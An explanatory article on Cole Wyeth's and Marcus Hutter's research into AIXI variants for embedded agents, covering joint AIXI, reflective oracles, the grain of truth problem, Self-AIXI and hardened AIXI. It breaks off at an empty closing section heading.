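# Cole Wyeth on embedded agency, AIXI variants and updateless decision theory

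## AIXI and the problem of an agent inside its world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about in advance. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a limit against which to compare agents that computers can run.

AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. Any agent that someone builds will be part of that world, running on hardware that the world can heat, damage or reprogram. Researchers call an agent embedded when it is part of the environment it reasons about. Cole Wyeth, a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo advised by Hutter, studies which changes to AIXI would turn it into a theory of embedded agents.

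Wyeth holds academic papers to a higher standard than posts on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appears. According to Wyeth's profile there, nearly all the strong claims in the papers should still stand in ten years, while the posts are a way to learn by writing and often involve changing one's mind. Since mid-2025, Wyeth has put most of the work online unpolished, long before publication, because Wyeth thinks human-level AI within a few years is likely enough (though under 50%) that speed matters more than academic success.

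### How AIXI chooses an action

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or its action probabilities, for every possible history of actions and percepts. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

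To do that it has to predict, and AIXI's method of prediction goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Solomonoff's universal distribution is a weighted average of a vast family of probability distributions over sequences of symbols:

$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is a finite sequence, the $\nu_i$ are all the lower semicomputable distributions, and the $w_i$ are positive weights that add up to at most one. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can compute estimates that rise toward the probability, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. The probabilities may add to less than one, since a program can stop producing output. Simpler distributions get more weight. One way to see why is to feed coin flips to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A particular ten-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a particular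 twenty-bit program about once in a million.

The mixture learns because it never gives a sequence less than $w_i$ times the probability that $\nu_i$ gives it. If $\nu_i$ is the source of the data, no other hypothesis can keep predicting the data better than $\nu_i$ for long. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite an error bound for data from a computable source. If a predictor that knows the source makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{E}$.

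Hutter carried this over from passive prediction to action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the resulting choice rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a candidate environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the universal computer that runs $q$ with the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ as input. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of every program that responds to those actions with exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from this sum when they contradict what has already happened. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. For each future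 step, the alternating $\sum$ and $\max$ operators average over the percepts that might arrive and select the best action given what has arrived so far. Finally, $\arg\max$ selects the action at step $k$ that begins the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

The actions enter this formula only as input to $U$. Hutter writes such an environment as $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the probability of the percepts up to step $t$ when the actions up to step $t$ are supplied as input. The environment is "chronological", which means that percepts depend only on actions already taken. The double bar does not denote ordinary conditional probability. Leike and Hutter stress that $\nu$ is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, so it assigns no probability to the actions. AIXI predicts its percepts but plans its actions without predicting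 them. Most of Wyeth's variants begin by having the agent predict its own actions too.

### The player and the game

Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrate the problem with someone playing a video game. The player, Alexei, sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, she is smaller than her world, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

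Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the same separation as a wall with two slits, one that lets sensory data in and one that lets motor signals out. Nothing else crosses the wall, so AIXI has no hypothesis in which the environment alters the agent's own code. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, makes the same point by joking that no video game has ever operated on its player's brain. The anvil problem is the well-known worry that a direct approximation of AIXI would predict no harm from dropping an anvil on its own computer.

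In Soares's own, milder example, an agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It could crack the box and take all ten, but only by a very long computation, and the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent runs hot. The reward therefore depends on how much heat the agent's computation gives off, and giving off heat is not one of its actions. Wyeth finds this case unconvincing because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn their consequences as it learns anything else, and if it does not control them, the game is somewhat unfair. This reply works when heat is a consequence the agent can observe, but not when heat makes the hardware carry out an action the agent never chose. Wyeth concedes that AIXI would not learn to predict such a failure.

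The other complaint is that Solomonoff's method handles every computable world by being larger than all of them, which an embedded agent cannot be. Shrinking the method does not help. Soares imagines a version that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. To simulate them all, this predictor must itself run for more than $t$ steps. Any world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

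### The computability gap

Something similar happens without any bounds, and there it is a theorem. AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI itself is harder to compute, since it has to weigh all of them together and then find the best action. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter first defined it, is not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce guesses that eventually settle on its actions. They trace this to two causes. The first is that detecting a tie between two equally good actions is hard, even though choosing between them is trivial. The second is that Hutter's original formula for long-run value conditions on the interaction never ending.

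Both obstacles can be overcome. If value is defined recursively and the agent accepts any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best, the agent is limit-computable, though still not computable. If the agent must choose an exactly optimal action under the same definition, Leike and Hutter's upper bound remains one level above limit-computable.

An environment in AIXI's class therefore cannot contain AIXI, because it would have to compute the agent's behaviour to produce the right percepts. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, and neither has a hypothesis that describes the environment it faces. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the situation where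 it is not "unrealizable", and the problem becomes acute when an agent tries to predict its own actions, since none of its hypotheses includes the process that produces them. Reflective oracles, a device from MIRI researchers that lets machines answer questions about machines like themselves, can put agent and environment on the same level of computability.

### What an action is evidence for

Unlike Alexei, an agent that predicts its own actions has to decide whether the fact that it is about to do something should change what it believes about the world. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent conditions its beliefs on each possible action and chooses the one that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the action with the best effects, without changing its beliefs about anything the action cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's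 *Causal Decision Theory* entry describes this as a contrast between auspiciousness and efficacy.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) formalise the difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. EDT weighs the possible values of a hidden fact $s$ about the world by $P(s\mid a)$, their probability given the action $a$, while CDT weighs them by $P(s)$. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. EDT takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT takes both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box. The paper's other example makes EDT look worse. A parasite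 makes people fond of cats, so stroking a kitten is evidence of infection, and an EDT agent refuses to stroke one even though stroking can't cause an infection.

AIXI is on the causal side because it reweights its candidate environments only by how well they predict percepts, not by which actions the agent chooses. An agent with a joint distribution over actions and percepts can also learn from its own choices, which could help it against copies of itself, but this creates a new problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain it will not take an action cannot calculate what would follow if it did, because the conditional probability is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring their agent's model to always give every action a nonzero probability.

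### Wyeth's approach

Many research programmes on the theory of agents start from AIXI's failings and build something else. Wyeth proposes to keep AIXI, change one assumption at a time and prove what happens. In his view, MIRI's researchers set a very ambitious goal, since a complete theory of embedded agency would explain how to design a superintelligence, leaving perhaps only alignment unsolved. The hardest part is limited computation. A theory that covered it would have to describe something like the best possible program for a given physical machine.

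By the 2025 post, Wyeth no longer believed that AIXI theory could deal directly with bounded reasoning. AIXI has no reason to limit its thinking or use a calculator. Wyeth considered having AIXI pass a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning engine, but concluded that AIXI's computing power would overwhelm anything interesting in the arrangement. Approximations of AIXI may still teach something. Rival programmes may too, but Wyeth expects a proper treatment through updateless decision theory to involve much of computational complexity theory and so to be hard to find. Updateless decision theory is the rule of following the policy that looked best before the evidence came in.

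The narrower question that remains is how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act. Wyeth raises the objection that a theory of such agents might be a "theory of nothing", because if the universe has bounded computation, so does everything in it, and no such agent could exist. One could try to treat the unbounded agent as a limit, by giving the agent and its world more and more computing power, but the answer might depend on which of them grows faster.

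Wyeth answers that some problems of embeddedness have little to do with computing power. An environment can corrupt the agent's code through a side-channel, a route of influence other than the official actions and percepts, and a faster processor does not close that route. Learning from one's own actions also raises the same puzzles at any speed. This is a fair reason to think the narrower question is substantive. It does not resolve the worry about limits, since an agent could respond soundly to side-channels and still behave differently depending on how it was scaled up.

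The worry returned in February 2026, in the comments on *"We are confused about agency"* (Wyeth, 2026). The post disputes a common refrain among agent theorists and argues that there are many specific confusions about agency rather than a general one. Wyeth commented that expected-utility maximisation works well for ideal agents and that a very clean theory of bounded agents is unlikely. A commenter objected that a comprehensive theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded ones as the bound goes to infinity. Wyeth answered that this constrains a clean bounded theory if one exists, but is not evidence that one does. If Wyeth is right, the unbounded theory may be the only clean one available, which is a reason to work on it but also to expect less from it in practice.

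By March 2026 Wyeth was less sure how much embeddedness matters for safety. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) grants that the objections from embedded agency are strong but suggests that they may matter less in a fairly slow takeoff, where self-improvement looks more like faster software engineering than like an agent rewriting itself. This argument is about how urgent the objections are, and it depends on self-improvement continuing to look that way. In the comments, Wyeth considers whether a system that learns to pursue reward would stop caring about its rewards after realising that it is an embedded agent and that they are just part of physics. Wyeth says the remaining confusion feels partly like a problem of embedded agency, but is "not confident at all" that this is the right frame.

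In July 2026 Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI and tries to apply the results to real systems. In the announcement, the lab lists how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve among the open questions, and says its work can be worthwhile without settling all of them. Wyeth provisionally takes a "modest stance" that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. In a footnote, the lab adds that Wyeth, increasingly convinced that there may be little time left, is moving from curiosity-driven work on the foundations of agency to direct safety research, partly because an earlier view of what language models could not do had led to poor predictions.

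## Predicting one's own actions: joint AIXI and reflective oracles

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions, which it normally treats only as input, is to apply Solomonoff's universal distribution to actions and percepts together. The distribution was designed for sequences of symbols, and an agent's full history, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, is such a sequence. Joint AIXI makes this change and otherwise plans as AIXI does. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no proof in the literature, so they tried to find one.

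### How an action becomes evidence

Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action the agent is considering. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept $e$ with

$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. Because $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ assigns to the history $h$ followed by the action $a$, a hypothesis gains weight for predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

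An invented example shows the effect. An agent can go left or right, and it has two hypotheses with equal prior weight. Under hypothesis A, the agent goes right with probability 0.9, and going right pays 0.2. Under hypothesis B, it goes right with probability 0.1, and going right pays 0.8. An agent that learns nothing from its own choice values going right at the plain average, 0.5. Joint AIXI's rule gives a different answer, because going right would be strong evidence for A:

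$$P(A\mid \text{right})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

Going right is then worth $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$. If going left were worth 0.4 under both hypotheses, the joint agent would go left, while the agent that ignores this evidence would go right.

Whether going left is sensible depends on why the action and the payoff are correlated. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, and the payoff depends on what the copy does, the agent's own choice is useful evidence about the payoff. If hypothesis A merely pairs a habit with a poor reward, going left is the same mistake the EDT agent makes when it refuses to stroke a kitten.

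Wyeth and Hutter compare the universal distribution with a narrower mixture, in which every hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment and the prior treats the two as independent. Under this mixture, an action provides no evidence about the environment, and the percept predictions match AIXI's up to a constant factor. The universal distribution includes these pairs and also hypotheses in which one program shapes both the agent and its environment.

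### An environment that copies the action

The simplest test is an environment with two actions, where each percept repeats the action just taken. AIXI's mixture learns this pattern because the environment is one of its hypotheses. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns it. Along that sequence, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole run of percepts falls to zero, while the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the same run stays above a fixed positive number.

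One mixture "dominates" another if it always assigns at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other assigns. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning rely on this property. Joint AIXI's predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's predictor either, because learning from actions should sometimes help.

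The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about bit sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it and an adversary picks the rest. The adversary's choices must be uncomputable, because if a program could generate them, a program could also generate the whole sequence, and Solomonoff's method would learn to predict it.

Normalising the predictor partly repairs this failure. It rescales the probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one, which removes the chance given to the output stopping. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the agent does. The copying environment is one of these, so the normalised predictor succeeds even on the adversary's sequence. The original predictor therefore fails because it keeps putting too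 much probability on the sequence ending, rather than on the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

The theorem is about prediction under the worst possible conditions, so it doesn't show that joint AIXI behaves badly. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because joint AIXI, like AIXI, lies outside its own hypotheses. But its real actions come from its own policy, which may never produce a sequence like the adversary's. Whether joint AIXI would learn to act well in ordinary environments remains unknown. To do better, one would want an agent that can predict its own policy.

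### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult for answers no program could compute. The best-known kind determines whether a given program will ever halt. It does not help here because it cannot determine this for programs that consult it. Those programs require a stronger oracle, programs that consult the stronger oracle require an even stronger one, and so on. A predictor built this way is therefore always one level above whatever it predicts.

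Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way out in 2015. Their reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, a paper they put online in August 2025, give a general definition. A query names a machine $T$ that can flip coins and consult the oracle, an input $x$, an output symbol $\alpha$ and a fraction $p$. Roughly, it asks whether $T$ outputs $\alpha$ on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid x)$ be the actual probability of that output when $T$ runs with oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if, for every $T$ and $x$, there are numbers $q_\alpha$ that add up to one over all the symbols and satisfy

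$$\lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid x)\;\le\; q_\alpha\;\le\; 1-\sum_{\beta\neq\alpha}\lambda_T^O(\beta\mid x)$$

such that the oracle answers yes whenever $p<q_\alpha$ and no whenever $p>q_\alpha$. When $p$ equals $q_\alpha$ exactly, it may answer either way or at random. If $T$ always produces an output, $q_\alpha$ is simply the probability of $\alpha$. If $T$ sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the symbols, and the definition does not fix how.

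The standard test is a machine designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It has two possible outputs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2, then outputs $\beta$ if the answer is yes and $\alpha$ if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability $1-r$.

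- If $r$ is below 1/2, output $\alpha$ has probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always say yes, which makes $r$ equal to 1.
- If $r$ is above 1/2, output $\alpha$ has probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always say no, which makes $r$ equal to 0.
- If $r$ is exactly 1/2, so is the probability of $\alpha$. The query falls on the one point where the oracle may answer at random, and there is no contradiction.

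So every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. A machine can still approximate any $q_\alpha$ as precisely as it likes by trying different values of $p$ and narrowing the range, but it can't find the exact value, which the defiant machine would need.

### Why some reflective oracles are limit-computable

The original proof that reflective oracles exist is a fixed-point argument, which gives no method for finding one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure that lists all possible queries and builds a table of answers. At stage $k$ the table covers the first $k$ queries, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The procedure tests the table by running the machines in those queries for $k$ steps and checking that no answer contradicts the outputs so far. If the table passes,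 the procedure extends it to the next query. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

The search cannot get stuck, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a table that passes at every stage. It also cannot backtrack forever, because each stage has only finitely many possible tables. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, so that oracle is limit-computable. A reflective oracle is thus also weaker than a halting oracle, because its random answers leave out enough information that no machine can use it to decide, for every program, whether it halts.

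Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. For a machine that never halts, an oracle can divide the missing probability in any way, including ways no program could approximate.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used the idea in 2015 to define reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are environments that machines with a reflective oracle can compute. The agent can then be a machine of the same kind. The main obstacle is detecting when two actions are equally good, which is also what made AIXI so hard to compute.

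The oracle avoids this problem. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wyeth and colleagues build a machine that outputs $\alpha$ with probability $\tfrac12[V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1]$ and ask the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. The oracle returns yes if $\alpha$ is better and no if $\beta$ is better. If the two are tied, it may return either answer, but both actions are then equally good, so the agent never has to find out whether there was a tie.

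With a limit-computable oracle, reflective AIXI is limit-computable too, which is a better computability result than anyone has shown for exactly optimal AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. Its one serious limitation, in their view, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own recursive self-improvement.

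### The grain of truth problem

Agents that can predict environments containing themselves can also learn about each other. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other while repeating the same game forever. They showed that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by switching strategy alone, if each acts optimally on beliefs that contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some positive probability to what the others are really doing.

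The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this can hold. The class has to contain the best responses of players who are uncertain which of its strategies they face. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in their class cooperates until some set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to uncertainty about these strategies is also in the class. Once the class includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. Adding the missing response doesn't help in general, because the players' beliefs must then cover it too, and that can change the best response again.

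The strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute form a class that is already closed in this way. The class includes every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and optimal responses to that mixture. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented this solution in a 2016 conference paper, focusing on players who do not know the rules of the game. Optimal Bayesian players can fail in that setting because they may avoid the risky actions that would teach them the rules. The paper therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Players who do this become ever more likely to be playing a nearly best response.

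Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, credit the conference paper as the first solution but say that it did not fully formulate or prove the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. Their longer paper fully formulates and proves that answer: in any computable repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs about each other are that dominant mixture eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

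This seems to conflict with known impossibility theorems, but one of them, by John Nachbar, does not apply to the oracle's class. It assumes that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the random strategy might reasonably make. The oracle's class contains a random strategy that violates this assumption, a relative of the defiant machine. At step $t$, it does the opposite of what the $t$-th machine in a list is likely to do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually makes a move that this random strategy would never make.

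In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, but a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless the two sides look exactly equally good. One would expect such a tie almost never to happen. Wyeth and colleagues explain that it can happen here because the way the oracle divides up missing probability influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

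### A policy class for Self-AIXI

The same class fills a gap in an agent that predicts itself. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI as an alternative to AIXI's exhaustive planning. It keeps one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and another over policies, $\zeta$, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

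where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and afterwards acting as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent optimises only its current action. That action goes into the history, $\zeta$ learns from it, and the next choice improves on a better prediction. Game-playing systems such as MuZero work in a related way, training a network to predict the moves that a search would find. In a small experiment, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

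Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI if $\zeta$ learns the agent's real policy, which requires that policy to be in the class $\zeta$ covers. They suggested adding it to the class and left the full question to later work. But the policy is defined in terms of $\zeta$, so adding it changes $\zeta$, and an agent using the new $\zeta$ may have a different policy.

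Wyeth and colleagues solve this by letting $\zeta$ range over the policies that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. They prove that this class contains a Self-AIXI policy if a program can estimate the predictions of the agent's mixture over environments to any precision. However, no program can list all the environments that can be estimated this way, which makes the result less useful. In a second theorem, they avoid this problem by letting the environments use the same oracle as the policies. In both cases the oracle breaks ties between actions, so the policy may be random.

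Wyeth and colleagues also correct an equation in the original paper. It averages over possible policies with the weights they had before the current action, which would make Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist for one step. They think this was probably unintended. In their version, an action changes what the agent expects itself to do later. The agent still learns nothing about the environment from its action except through the percepts that follow, because the two mixtures are separate. Self-AIXI therefore remains a dualistic agent even though it has a model of itself.

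### Which oracle, and why the same one?

All the results about several players assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and hard to justify. There are many reflective oracles, which differ in their answers about machines that fail to halt, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another. Players with different oracles would have no guarantee of learning to predict each other. Sharing an oracle matters in the matching-pennies result, where the oracle's arbitrary choices help keep the players in equilibrium.

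They find the assumption easier to accept for a single agent that predicts itself, because it makes sense for one agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. The real environment need not use an oracle at all, as long as it is in the class. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something that plays the oracle's role. They leave open whether the grain of truth problem has other, quite different solutions. They also ask what does not depend on the choice of oracle. Every probability distribution that a program can estimate to any chosen precision is available with every reflective oracle, but they do not know whether any others are.

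### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

In November 2025, a team at Google that included Hutter published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), which starts from the problem of agents that learn alongside other learning agents. Each hypothesis in its framework is a "universe", a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent conditions on its actions, as EDT requires. The framework combines the design of joint AIXI with a class of hypotheses large enough to contain the agent.

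In one version of the framework, the universes have access to a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's policy needs only that oracle, and that combining such agents with an environment of the same kind gives a universe already among the hypotheses. The agent's predictions therefore converge to the truth along the history it experiences. Joint AIXI's known failure does not carry over, because no adversary chooses the actions.

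The framework also gives an agent a reason to treat its own actions as evidence. A universe with two copies of an agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a simplicity prior gives it more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent that recognises the similarity cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. But the prior also links policy and environment where no copy exists, as in the left-or-right example, and an agent has little chance to correct a false link to an action it almost never takes.

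The team's other version replaces the reflective oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", an oracle that answers questions about the predictions of one particular mixture over machines that can consult that oracle. When a machine fails to halt, its missing probability drops out of the mixture, as in Solomonoff's original method, instead of going to arbitrary outputs. This partly addresses the worry about which oracle to use, but all agents must now share the same prior as well as the same oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior allows only one such inductor. Each machine may also consult the oracle only a limited number of times per output, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Their agents instead plan further ahead, and more precisely, as time goes on.

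Wyeth was not involved in the paper but had been in contact with its authors for some months, and says the two sides independently reached the idea of a joint distribution with a grain of truth. The proofs are less independent, since the reflective-oracle version builds on results from Wyeth and colleagues and from the 2016 paper. Wyeth places the new inductor about halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. When a commenter joked that a new decision theory had arrived, Wyeth replied that it was really a mathematically rigorous, embedded form of EDT. It still updates on evidence, so in Wyeth's view it is not very close to updateless decision theory.

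## Acting when one's own actions may go wrong: self-reflective AIXI

An agent that predicts its own actions can also predict that some of them will go wrong. AIXI can't do this. The best-known consequence is the anvil problem, the worry that a system built to approximate AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not do this. For much of history people believed in immaterial souls, and they mostly managed fine. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about this for some time, until they noticed that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines what it does after any history its own choices could produce, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen.

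### Recalculating the past

The usual way to fill the gap is to let AIXI keep choosing the best action given everything that has happened so far. Wyeth compares this to watching a dim friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. AIXI doesn't treat the friend's mistakes as evidence of how it will play. If someone sticks electrodes into AIXI's hardware and makes it act badly, it treats those actions the same way. Wyeth calls such interference action corruption, meaning that the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose.

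Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.8 for working in a cool room. In a hot room, it gets 1 if it holds on to a canister and 0 if it drops it. It always decides to hold on, but the radiation makes it drop the canister 30% of the time, so its expected reward in the hot room is only 0.7. AIXI's history contains the actions that the robot carried out, and from them it correctly learns that holding on gives a reward of 1 and dropping gives 0. It therefore plans to hold on, expects a reward of 1, and goes back into the hot room every time.

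Wyeth's version of Soares's Heating Up game, which involves a heat-sensitive box of prizes, poses the same problem. Overheating corrupts the agent's actions, but AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them.

Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, ignores the record of actions. At each step it takes the percepts received so far and works out what AIXI would have chosen all along:

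$$a^*(e)_t:=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big)$$

Hardened AIXI then acts as AIXI would after this recalculated history. The history now shows that when the robot chose to hold on in the hot room, it got nothing in three visits out of ten. Hardened AIXI treats the dropped canisters as a fact about the room, so it values choosing to hold on there at 0.7 and works in the cool room.

Wyeth proved that this works in general. Let $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})$ be the probability that the body carries out $a'_t$ when the agent has chosen $a_t$. The environment $\mu$ responds to the actions carried out. Averaging over everything the body might do gives a new environment, $\mu_f$, that responds to the actions chosen:

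$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}):=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i})$$

Write $\pi_H$ for hardened AIXI's policy, $f\circ\pi_H$ for the same policy after corruption, and $\mu^{\pi}$ for the distribution over histories when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. Then

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_H}(a'e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*(e)e_{1:t})$$

Hardened AIXI with a corrupted body receives any given string of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in a world that contains the corruption. It therefore collects the same expected reward. The probabilities are equal because the recalculated actions depend only on the percepts. Substituting those actions into the left side gives the definition of $\mu_f$.

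Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem builds on this theorem but is less formal. Before giving the system powerful actuators, engineers would tamper with its hardware in harmless ways. Hardened AIXI would find that its choices lose their usual effects in a pattern that follows the laws of physics. The simplest hypotheses that fit this pattern also predict that crushing the computer causes permanent corruption, possibly with zero reward forever. In an earlier dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, a character similarly suggests sticking a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down. The dialogue also warns that reinforcement learning is less reliable when a single act can kill. Wyeth's answer therefore depends on lessons from harmless tampering carrying over to fatal damage, which the theorem does not guarantee.

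Readers of Wyeth's post raised a different objection. One argued that believing in souls never endangered people because injuries hurt, and asked what AIXI has in place of pain. Another pointed out that some people who feel no pain do the equivalent of dropping anvils on their heads, such as poking themselves in the eye until they go blind or jumping off roofs to impress their friends. Wyeth replied that a negative reward for damage is the standard equivalent of pain and seems wise to include. Without it, engineers would have to protect the system until it learned enough to protect itself. Wyeth answered the worry that nobody could explain to AIXI what its body is by saying that anyone who builds such a system has to specify where its rewards come from anyway, and damage sensors can supply some of them. That seems right, but pain only gives the agent a reason to avoid whatever sets off the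 sensors. Ordinary AIXI would still fail to foresee a flipped bit that sets off none.

Hardened AIXI has its own weakness. No real machine can calculate what AIXI would have done, so it would have to use an approximation that improves with more computing power. Wyeth suspects that such a system might come to regard its earlier, weaker choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, but has not been able to prove it. A commenter argued that an agent can foresee the effects of damage more easily than those of a large upgrade. Wyeth agreed that this was possible and called the pursuit of computing power an interesting open question.

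### Choosing one action at a time

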